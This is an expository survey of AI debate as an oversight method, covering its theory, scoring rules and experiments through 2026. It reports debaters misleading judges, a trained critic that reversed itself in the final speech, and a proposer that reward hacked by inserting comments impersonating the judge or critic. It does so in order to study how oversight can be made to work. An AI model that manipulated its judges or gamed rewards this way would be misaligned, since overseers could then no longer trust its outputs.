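Irving and colleagues say that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they don't know whether it works in general. With addition, each item has a fixed score that the judge can check without looking at the others. But the weight of one piece of evidence often depends on the rest. If two experts vouch for the picture, the second opinion is worth much less if the second expert had already read the first one's report.

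Probability theory offers a way to keep the addition. Let $H$ be the claim that the artist painted the picture, and let $e_1,\dots,e_n$ be the pieces of evidence. Then

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\neg H\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}=\log\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(e_i\mid H,e_1,\dots,e_{i-1})}{P(e_i\mid \neg H,e_1,\dots,e_{i-1})}.$$

Each term in the sum is the score of one piece of evidence, given all the earlier ones. These scores always add up correctly. But the judge can't check the twentieth score without considering the first nineteen pieces of evidence. So the debate narrows the dispute to one number, but the judge's task is not much smaller.

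Weak evidence is also unfairly easy for Bob to attack, since he can always say that a single point proves little. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that Bob can attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that such debates need testing.

The reward also has to change. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99 percent. If the judge picks whichever debater gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, the dishonest one wins 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score the debaters by the logarithm of that probability. Relative to the honest debater, the dishonest one then gains 0.02 points in 98 cases out of 100 and loses 5.3 points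 in the other two, for an average loss of about 0.09. This scoring works only if somebody eventually finds out whether the claim was true.

### Two facts out of five

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), an economics paper written long before AI debate, studies what a listener can learn from a debate too short to cover all the evidence. In its model, five equally important facts each favour one of two debaters, and the listener wants to side with whoever has at least three. The debaters know all five facts. They can't lie, and each can present only facts that favour them. The listener has time to hear two facts.

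There are 32 ways the facts could fall, and Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many of them lead the listener to the wrong side:

| Rule | Mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater speaks and wins by presenting any two facts | 10 |
| One debater speaks and wins with two facts from {1, 2, 3} or with both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both present one fact at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| One presents a fact and the other replies, under the best rule | 3 |

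Under the best rule for a debate with a reply, if Alice presents fact 1, Bob wins only by replying with fact 2, and if she presents fact 3, he needs fact 4. Strangely, facts 1 and 3 don't answer each other, although they carry equal weight and are unrelated. The rule works because the listener also learns from Bob's reply what he couldn't say. If he answers fact 1 with fact 3, the listener can infer that fact 2 favours Alice, since he would otherwise have used it.

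People seem to reason a little like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had shown that it had worsened in Bangkok. The students could reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, though its closeness to Bangkok has nothing to do with the question. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78 percent of another group chose Brussels.

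But a human judge probably couldn't apply the best rule, because it has to list the right replies to each fact. Glazer and Rubinstein also tried rules stated using only the categories "Far East city" and "other city". The best of these that allows a reply makes seven mistakes, compared with four when only one debater speaks.

They also mention a debate that produces no mistakes. Alice lists three facts that she says favour her, and Bob wins if he can show that one of them favours him. This is essentially the reply that Irving and colleagues gave 17 years later. Alice's list summarizes the evidence, and the listener has to check only one fact. The method extends to larger majorities, so with 99 studies, Alice would list 50. But Bob must know which item on the list is false, and this difficulty led researchers to stable arguments.

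### Debaters who can't summarize

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate without summaries. Both debaters know everything about the world, and each first answers the question with a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a bridge is safe. They then take turns revealing one true fact each for $N$ rounds. The judge starts with accurate background beliefs and updates them correctly, except for ignoring that the debaters chose which facts to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate does better.

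If the answer depends on at most $N$ facts, optimal play produces the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant fact, the judge's answer can be completely wrong. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all eleven of its cables are sound, and the debate has ten rounds. Alice shows that ten cables are sound, while Bob reveals only irrelevant facts. If the judge thinks the last cable has an even chance of being sound, they give the bridge a 50 percent chance of being safe. If they think unseen cables are almost always faulty, they put that chance near zero, even though the bridge is safe.

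Bob can also waste Alice's time by pointing out an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. If explaining the solution takes five rounds and Alice has only four left, the judge never hears the whole answer.

Debate does just as badly on the odd-or-even question in this model. If 11 bits matter and each debater can reveal only ten, either debater can keep the judge at 50 percent by revealing none of the 11. The single-step challenge settles the question easily, because Alice has to commit to a value for every gate. Kovařík and Carey think high-level claims and commitments of this kind are probably critical to debate, but their model doesn't include them.

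If the judge expects nearly all the bits to be 0, they will be confident but keep changing their mind. Suppose all 11 bits are 1 but the judge thinks each has only a 1 percent chance of being 1. After seeing the first bit, they are 91 percent sure that the number of 1s is odd. After the second, they are 92 percent sure that it is even. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for such failures by running the debate again with the speakers in the opposite order. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth.

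Their results are better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, as the pros and cons of a car roughly are. Each fact then shifts the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount, so each debater starts with their strongest fact and the order of speaking no longer matters.

Even then, a short debate favours the side with a few strong points. Suppose the odds start even. Alice has three facts that each multiply the odds in her favour by four, and Bob has twelve that each halve them:

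| Rounds | Odds for Alice's side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 1 to 64 | 1.5% |

The last row shows the true answer. After three rounds the judge is badly wrong, and swapping the speakers doesn't reveal the error because the result stays the same. A judge who knew that 15 facts were relevant could at least tell that nine were missing, and that Bob's nine next-best facts might bring the odds down to 1 to 64. If Bob could say "I have twelve facts like this" and let Alice dispute one, three rounds would be plenty.

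Kovařík and Carey also prove that a debate can get close to the truth early if the importance of the facts falls off fast enough. In one version, each fact can matter at most half as much as the one before, and each turn reveals one binary digit of one fact. After 100 rounds, the error is less than a thousandth of the range of possible answers. They leave open which real debates have this property.

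### Plausible steps, implausible whole

In a noisy simulation, an implausible result can consist entirely of plausible steps. Suppose a simple epidemic model uses a coin toss each day to decide whether the number of new cases rises or falls by one. Alice claims that cases will rise for 100 days in a row. Whichever day Bob challenges, the judge will find only that cases rose by one, which happens half the time. The chance of 100 rises in a row is about one in $10^{30}$.

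If Alice claims a false ending in the Game of Life, at least one of the steps she claims must also be false. But if the game includes random noise, she can choose the outcome of every coin toss without ever claiming something impossible.

Irving and colleagues consider several remedies. One is to specify the coin tosses in the question in advance, which makes the simulation deterministic, so the PSPACE theorem applies again. But they doubt that real debaters could learn to predict the result, especially in a chaotic system such as the weather, where tiny differences grow quickly.

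Bob could instead point to a statistic that looks wrong. In the epidemic example, he could count the rises, since a 100-day run should have about 50 and will have 70 or more only about once in 25,000 runs. But Irving and colleagues don't believe that a revealing statistic exists in every case. Bob could also show another plausible run in which the epidemic dies out, as evidence that one run can't settle the question, but a dishonest debater could do the same against a typical run. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

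The debaters could also generate the noise together, as they do in doubly-efficient debate when people's verdicts vary. Alice then couldn't choose the noise herself. But that protocol goes through the task one step at a time, so it would work for 100 days of an epidemic but not for the $2^{100}$ steps that halving can handle.

To dispute even an ordinary statistic, such as the average of a million measurements, the debaters must halve the data about 20 times. Irving and colleagues note that the debaters also need a way to describe each half that the judge understands.

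### What experts know but can't lay out

A radiologist who has looked at 50,000 scans may see at once that a shadow is a tumour. If asked why, they can mention its edge and its density, but their confidence comes mostly from having seen so many scans. A layperson who applied the same criteria would do much worse.

Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that people know things in broadly two ways, by reasoning step by step, as in logic or calculation, or by learning from data and generalizing, as in pattern recognition. Debate checks the first kind of knowledge. They think it plausible that a substantial share of what a model knows can be supported by an argument whose every step a person could understand.

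Knowledge from data is an extreme case of weak evidence. Each scan changed the radiologist's judgement slightly, and its effect depended on the scans before it. Alice can't list 50,000 scans with a score for each, because she doesn't know the scores. Even if she knew them, a judge who looked at one scan couldn't tell whether its score was right.

She could argue from her record instead. If she has been right about 95 percent of similar scans, the judge can check that in a few minutes without learning radiology. This is a good short argument, and patients often rely on it. But it only works if somebody found out the truth in those past cases, for example through biopsies, and if the new case resembles them. An AI system that recommends a new economic policy may have no such record. A record also can't show whether the system is being honest this time.

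The judge may also not know some methods of reasoning. Irving and colleagues point out that a person who doesn't understand probability may be unable to judge an argument that combines evidence correctly. Alice would first have to convince them that the method is sound. More advanced AI systems might use methods as far beyond probability theory as probability theory is beyond guesswork, and it might be impossible to convince anyone within a debate that those methods are sound.

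Barnes and Christiano concluded that supervising this kind of knowledge may require ways to trust what a model has learned from data, rather than checking each answer by debate. One candidate is imitative generalization, in which a model looks for background knowledge that would let people make good predictions themselves. For the radiologist, that might be a guide to reading scans, tested by whether people who use it correctly read scans with known diagnoses. Debate could help check the guide, but people would trust it mainly because of the test results.

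### Are viruses alive?

Viruses carry genes and evolve, but they can't reproduce without a host's cells. People who know this still disagree about whether viruses are alive, because they use the word "alive" differently. If Alice says yes and Bob says no, there may be no false step for either to find.

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem with statements like "The King of France is bald", which seems neither true nor false when France has no king. They changed the rules so that debaters argue about which of two answers to a question is better. Alice could say that viruses are alive if life means evolving, but not if it means reproducing unaided. Bob would then have to argue that a plain yes or no is more useful. This helps with many vague questions, though which answer is better can depend on why the person asked.

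Turning the question into a choice between two actions often helps. For example, a laboratory manager may need to decide whether to store viruses under the safety rules for bacteria. The debaters can compare the risks and costs of each policy without having to define life.

But "better" can hide a disagreement about values. Kovařík and Carey give the example of asking which of two immigration policies would benefit society more. Their framework needs a function that measures how far each answer is from the truth. To write one for immigration, somebody would have to decide how much weight to give wages, tradition and the welfare of would-be immigrants, and much of the public disagreement is about those weights.

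The format can also favour one option for reasons unrelated to its merits. In *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias*, Spiegler models debates in which each option has a set of arguments for and against it. In his model, arguments against an option matter more than arguments for it, and some objections that apply equally to the status quo and to a comprehensive reform still decide the debate in favour of the status quo.

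Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept that debate works for telling whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, yet doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They ask whether argument can move people away from initial moral feelings that are wrong. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. They suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are often biased, then testing whether debates with two or three steps reduce the bias. The experimenters would need to know which answers are biased, and people disagree about that too on the most disputed moral questions.

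One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post doubted that comparing arguments step by step could settle most real disputes, because people argue most about questions on which their worldviews clash, and worldviews tend to be nearly self-consistent. For example, the objection that a God who created life would have to be more complex than life doesn't persuade a believer who holds that God is perfectly simple. Each side has a premise that lets it reject the other's decisive step. Another reader replied that the believer could say the same of the critic, since every argument starts from assumptions it doesn't prove.

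Two judges with different premises can reach opposite verdicts in the same debate without either making a mistake in reasoning. Polling many judges gives a more informative answer, such as "60 percent prefer the first policy", but a poll measures opinion and doesn't establish which policy is right.

Polling about a single step can also exaggerate how much people agree. Suppose a moral argument has ten steps, and 90 percent of people accept each one. If the doubts about different steps are unrelated, only about 35 percent of people accept all ten. When a debate narrows the dispute to one step, a poll on that step will show 90 percent support, even though most people would reject the argument if they considered all of it.

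### Do hard questions come apart?

Many of these difficulties raise the same issue, which is whether hard questions can be split into pieces that people can judge separately. The idea that sophisticated thinking can be split up in this way is known as factored cognition. In the comments on Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah distinguishes a strong version from a weak one:

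- In the strong version, a person can either answer any question directly or split it into subquestions and combine the answers.
- In the weak version, a suitable tree of subquestions exists for every question, and a person can check each part of it, but doesn't have to be able to find it.

Amplification needs the strong version because people split up the questions themselves. Debate needs only the weak version, which is close to Harth's hypothesis, as long as the debaters can find the tree.

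Sceptics point to companies and government departments. Assembly lines show that some work divides well, but people who design a complicated product together spend much of their time explaining things to each other. The best way to fix one component may be to change another, which nobody will notice if each person sees only their own part. Adding people often makes these problems worse, even when everyone means well. Sceptics also stress that a method that splits everything can fail because of one part that doesn't split. If a project has 100 parts and each has a 99 percent chance of splitting cleanly, the chance that they all do is 37 percent.

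More hopeful researchers reply that copies of one AI system would have no office politics and could practise a detailed way of working together. This might help, but it doesn't show that the necessary pieces exist.

The experience of companies is stronger evidence against amplification than against debate. A debater can work on the whole problem, notice that changing one component would fix another, and only afterwards explain the answer in pieces. Checking an answer piece by piece is usually easier than producing it that way. But the judge still has a similar difficulty, because if a design choice makes sense only in view of the whole product, nobody can judge it on its own.

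Demski tried to defend debate without assuming that good answers split into pieces. He assumed instead that every bad argument has what he calls a defeater, an explanation of why the argument is bad that would convince the judge. If a defeater is itself misleading, it has a defeater too. The assumption extends Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if an outcome would be terrible by our own values, someone could explain to us why. Demski considers it plausible but not clearly true.

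In his version, the judge assesses each statement as it comes, assuming that nobody will refute it. A debater gains 1 point for a convincing refutation and loses 2 for being refuted, and can concede at any time. Demski's example is what to do with a $100 bill found on the street:

1. The first AI suggests buying a kitten.
2. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. The judge is convinced.
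3. The first replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that everyone at work is too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The judge is convinced again.
4. The second concedes.

Each AI ends with −1 point. The penalty is larger than the reward so that a beaten debater will concede. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the debate ends after any given turn. A dishonest comeback earns 1 point immediately, and the opponent refutes it if the debate continues. With a penalty of 1, the comeback gains 0.1 points on average, so the debater would try it. With a penalty of 2, it loses 0.8 on average, so conceding is better.

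Kovařík argued earlier that rewards should stay zero-sum. He imagined a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but would also have a 10 percent chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but may keep quiet if it makes both sides lose.

Shah found a similar problem in Demski's scoring. An honest debater who exposes a lie risks losing 2 points if the liar responds with another convincing lie. If such a response is more than 50 percent likely, the honest debater does better by conceding. Demski later added a note to the post admitting that he hadn't given much of an argument for scoring that isn't zero-sum. Shah withdrew his claim that Demski's assumption implies the weak version of factored cognition.

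They also agreed that no scoring rule can help if every argument, honest or not, has a reply that convinces the judge. Honest arguments must at least be harder to refute convincingly than dishonest ones, which is close to the central claim of the 2018 paper. Demski's approach therefore removes the assumption about splitting but still needs honest arguments to have this advantage.

Demski also claims less for debate of this kind, arguing only that it can reach NP, not PSPACE. He imagines a judge who checks routes for a travelling salesman but approves any route described as "democratic" or "peaceful" without adding up the distances. A second debater can point this out, and the judge then does the addition. The extra turns correct the judge's mistakes but don't let the judge answer harder questions. That may be a realistic goal for many practical decisions, where a person could recognize a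 good plan but might also be fooled by a bad one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, expects the judge to fail in a more basic way. In the comments on *Why I'm excited about Debate* (Ngo, 2021), he argues that people evolved to tell good arguments from bad ones under pressure only from other people, so a system that searches much harder for arguments people rate highly will find ones that exploit unknown weaknesses.

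He illustrates this with a statistical example. Suppose an argument's rating is its true merit plus an error, and the two are independent and have equal variance. An argument rated 3 points above average is then, on average, only 1.5 points better. If the variance of the error is ten times that of merit, an argument rated 11 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. The error may also be much larger for some kinds of argument than for others, and a search for high ratings will then tend to find the kinds with larger errors.

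Yudkowsky's example is a single AI system that produces highly rated sentences, with no opponent to point out the errors. Ngo agreed with the argument and gave it as one of his reasons for valuing debate, which he hoped would let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. Another commenter suggested having the judge assess each step separately, as in a mathematical proof, where a harder theorem doesn't need harder steps, but found it hard to know whether this was possible for arbitrary questions. Ngo expects debate to fail eventually as arguments get more complex. He hopes that by then it will have helped researchers find a way to align AI systems that keeps working as they improve, but says he has no strong intuition about whether this hope is justified.

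## What have experiments shown?

Researchers can test part of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Ngo by holding debates about questions whose answers they already know, then counting how often the judge chooses the right answer. The first such experiment didn't use human judges or language.

### Six pixels

For their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which digit appeared in a handwritten image from MNIST, a standard test set for image recognition. The debaters saw all 784 pixels of the image, but the judge, a neural network, saw only the ones they revealed. They took turns revealing one inked pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose pixels that misled the judge.

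The judge had learned to recognize digits from random pixels, so the first column of percentages is its accuracy without a debate. The other two columns show how often the honest debater wins.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A four-pixel debate in which the liar had to commit in advance gave better results than a six-pixel debate in which it didn't. Irving and colleagues explain that when a debater declares its argument in advance, the debate has fewer possible arguments to cover. Alice also had to commit in advance in the prime-counting debate.

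The dishonest debater could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The honest debater lost some of these debates because the rules only let the debaters reveal ink. To prove that a digit isn't an 8, the honest debater would need to show a blank spot where an 8 has ink.

These debaters were also unusually strong because they chose each move by simulating 10,000 games scored by the actual judge, which no debater could do with a human judge.

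In a version for people, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and describe it to a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal one pixel per debate. Alice might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and Bob might say that it's a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also leave some green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel. If a debater never reveals a pixel to dispute the other's claim about a colour, they have in effect accepted that claim. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult, but they left formal tests to later work.

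### Ninety percent in ten minutes

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran debates on physics problems at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020. They wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time within ten minutes. Free-text debates missed this target, even when capable judges had about an hour. The team then switched to short structured claims and let debaters question copies of each other, but later found obfuscated arguments in the same kind of problem.

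Most later experiments have tested only whether debate significantly improves on some baseline. Barnes argued for demanding very high reliability instead, because failures in the most important cases may not be visible in an average. Suppose two debate formats both produce the right verdict 75 percent of the time. In one, every question has a 75 percent chance of a right verdict, so a majority vote of 25 independent judges would be right more than 99 percent of the time. In the other, judges are always right about three-quarters of the questions and always wrong about the rest. Adding judges to the second format wouldn't help, and training would teach the debaters to lie on the questions where lying wins.

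A 90 percent target doesn't completely solve this problem, since judges could meet it and still be wrong every time about one question in ten. To find out whether they are, experimenters would have to repeat debates on the same question and let the dishonest debater look for weak spots. The MNIST experiment came close to this, because its liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best.

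Around the same time, the research organization Ought tested whether people can judge an argument one step at a time, as the single-step challenge requires, by showing each judge only one step. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that these judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This is a warning for the theory, which lets a debate narrow an enormous argument to one step only because it assumes the judge will get that step right.

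### A story the judge hasn't read

Researchers next turned to reading comprehension. Many of them used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two papers on whether arguments for opposing answers help people who don't have full access to the passage. One tested a single turn of debate and the other tested two. Debate did not make people significantly more accurate in either study.

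*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, reported the first clear success with human judges. The judges could read only the passages of a story that the debaters quoted. For comparison, other judges took part in a "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. Zhang and colleagues report that many of the errors in consultancies happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent can correct.

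The later experiment doesn't establish that Parrish and colleagues' debates were just too short. It also hid the whole story from judges and used skilled human debaters, so we can't tell how much the extra turns contributed. When GPT-4 debated instead of people, debate did no better than consultancy.

Experiments with stronger model debaters soon gave better results. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that human judges were right 88 percent of the time after debates between language models, compared with 60 percent for a naive baseline. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues then trained a model to win debates against itself, and reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With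 Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that this training improved the judge's accuracy. Again, the judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

All these experiments give the debaters information that the judge lacks. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018 as a substitute for debaters who are more intelligent than the judge. The substitute makes experiments possible, but it may also make short debates look easier than they are. If a story says on page nine why the captain left the ship, a debate about that question can be short because one quotation settles it. Somebody has to find the sentence, but the judge can understand it in seconds, much as they can check a salesman's tour.

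Two 2025 papers apply the same design to material other than fiction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged claims about COVID-19 without seeing the scientific articles behind them. *Debating for Better Reasoning* used pictures that the judge couldn't see. That judge can't even check a quotation, and the paper warns that an eloquent model could mislead the judge by describing things that aren't in the picture.

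Michael and colleagues caution that their result might not hold for harder questions or ones that draw on a large body of knowledge. They add that on some questions the best strategy for both debaters might produce arguments too complex for the judge to follow, and the debate would end in a stalemate.

### When there is nothing to quote

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind extended these experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and images, using weaker models to judge stronger ones. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but by a smaller margin. When the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge to answer alone.

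Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may also come from the baseline's design, because a consultant who has to defend a wrong answer half the time is a poor adviser. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed this handicap by having a strong model propose its own answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic says whether it agrees, and then both speak twice. The weaker judge sees the problem, the answer and all the speeches, and decides whether the answer is correct. In the baseline, the proposer argues for its answer without a critic.

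Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models tested, and made no difference for the other two. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong answers. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second adviser didn't produce the same gain, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

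Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarizing it. One of the models that didn't benefit was gpt-oss-20B. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking 67 to 82 percent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 percent of the time with one. The paper says that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that a debate can lead a judge to do less of its own checking.

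The best recent evidence about people comes from Carro and colleagues' October 2026 experiment, which included the question about supersonic aircraft. It had 507 participants, and the debaters had no secret document to quote from. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge could read the whole debate in about two and a half minutes. For comparison, some judges could question a single adviser.

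| What the human judges had | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. Debate clearly moved people toward the right answer, which a single adviser didn't. But 57.6 percent accuracy is far below OpenAI's 90 percent target, even allowing for the different questions. Carro and colleagues also looked at judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 after the debate. These were about a quarter of all judgements, and 75 percent of them were right.

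More discussion didn't help much either. In another condition, groups of judges discussed the question for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63 percent. Voting helped more, as one would expect if the judges' mistakes were partly independent.

The results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 also started at 85 percent but fell to 79, though the drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72 percent to 48. Gemma's result fits the suggestion that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started with the same accuracy and moved in opposite directions, so we can't tell from a judge's accuracy before the debate which side of the threshold it is on.

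Joshua Engels and colleagues found a smoother relationship in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges did better as their general ability increased, while the debaters' performance stayed flat. Elasky and colleagues add that debate did best of the paper's four oversight games at any given gap in ability, but that success in all four fell as the gap widened.

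### Training models to debate

The 2018 paper proposed debate as a training method, but most experiments so far have only used finished models as debaters. Those experiments can't show what debaters would learn if they were trained to win. Two projects in 2026 did train language models through debate, using mathematics problems for which the researchers had an answer key and no text was hidden from the judge. In both, a proposer writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The same model is trained to play both proposer and critic.

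In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, Lennie Wells and Joan Velja compared a two-turn debate, with one proposal and one critique, to a four-turn debate that added a rebuttal and a final speech by the critic. With a weak judge, both versions produced better solutions than training without a critic, but worse ones than training on the answer key. They ran each kind of training only once.

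Meanwhile, the judge in the four-turn debates rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh language. The critic also learned to say at first that the proposal seemed correct, then attack it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and Velja blame the rules, which reward the critic only for getting solutions rejected and give it the last word.

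The solutions kept improving while the verdicts got worse. This can happen because training only requires the judge to be more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one, which can be true even if it rejects most solutions. The result is some evidence against Barnes's standard, since it suggests that training can work with an unreliable judge. However, competition mathematics may contain few questions on which a wrong answer is more convincing than the right one, and Barnes's standard is meant to catch those questions.

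The second project, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), studied whether debate prevents reward hacking, in which a model learns to please the judge instead of doing the task well. Without a critic, the proposer quickly learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30 percent of the way through training it did so about 90 percent of the time. Its reward went up while its accuracy went down.

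With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the proposer's accuracy held up for much longer. The gain in peak accuracy was modest:

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. On a task with no answer key, nobody would know when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy peaks and then collapses is risky.

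Kenton and colleagues got these results only by keeping the critic brief. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because length swayed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this. Irving and colleagues had suggested short statements in 2018 for a similar reason, since manipulating a person would be harder in one sentence than in many. A short debate can therefore protect the judge as well as save time. But a critic can't fully explain a subtle mistake in 100 words, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their limit rules out some explanations that would have helped.

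Word limits may also explain part of the difference between the two projects. Wells and Velja's critic could write up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) per turn, and it learned to overwhelm the judge much as Kenton and colleagues' critic had before they set a word limit. The projects also used different models and problems, so this is only a plausible guess.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones accurately when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. So a debater that can identify the right answer may still need a better judge, or more room to explain, to defend that answer successfully.

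Neither project used the protocols that are supposed to defeat obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models on one of these, prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives probabilities instead of looking for the flaw. They used QuALITY questions and small models with one to eight billion parameters. Bob's estimates hardly improved, and Alice's behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate, her subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob's estimates were all close to 50 percent.

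Guan and Hou see this as evidence that ordinary training may be unable to reach an equilibrium that is good in theory. Their experiment is a weak test of that idea. They trained Bob to make accurate estimates, not to win a zero-sum game against Alice, and the final verdicts came from another AI model and were noisy. Obfuscation arises in deep arguments, but these debates were shallow and Guan and Hou didn't measure it. The result does show that a model needs to be able to break down a claim sensibly before training can reward it for doing so honestly.

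### Does the judge's opinion settle?

Irving and colleagues proposed testing whether a debate is long enough by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate and checking that it settles by the end. This check matters for any claim about short debates because, even if judges are highly accurate after three turns, a fourth might change their verdicts.

The recent experiments differ somewhat from this test. Carro and colleagues, for example, asked for opinions before and after the whole debate, but not between turns. Elasky and colleagues came closer by comparing verdicts from judges who saw only the opening speeches with verdicts from judges who also saw the rebuttals. For the three pairs of models where debate helped, 94 to 99 percent of the verdicts were the same, so nearly all of debate's effect came from one critique.

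Other experiments tested how an extra turn affects the quality of the proposer's answers. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), a model wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers then worked out which solutions would do best in a debate. This imitates some of the effects of training without changing the model, but it took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per problem, and each further turn would multiply the number of calls. They therefore tested only 28 problems in their main experiments.

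Adding a critique generally produced more accurate answers than choosing whichever answer the judge liked best. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming problems and visual puzzles but made results worse on Lean proofs. To check whether the debates helped only because they contained more text, Arcadia Alignment also tried giving the proposer the same number of extra tokens to think with. This helped less than debate on the programming problems and puzzles, but more on the Lean proofs.

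| Experiment | What the longer debate added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | rebuttals by both sides | almost no change in verdicts where debate helped |
| Kenton and colleagues, normal judge | a rebuttal | no advantage |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | a rebuttal | more reliable verdicts and better answers |
| Arcadia Alignment | a rebuttal | better answers on programming and puzzles, worse on Lean proofs |
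| Wells and Velja | a rebuttal and a final attack | the critic learned to reverse itself in the last speech |

Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The extra turn made up for much of the lost ability. This is encouraging for debate, because people supervising very capable systems would be in a similar position. It also means that experiments with fairly strong judges may lead researchers to underestimate how long debates need to be.

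Wells and Velja's critic shows the kind of failure the 2018 test was designed to catch. A judge who heard the critic endorse a solution and then condemn it would probably change their opinion at the end. Asking for the judge's view before the last speech, or letting the proposer answer that speech, would reveal this.

A judge's opinion can settle and still be wrong, though. Elasky and colleagues' weaker judges often repeated the critic's view without checking it, and such a judge could hold the same opinion through any number of rebuttals. The convergence test therefore needs to be paired with a test of accuracy, which again requires questions with known answers.

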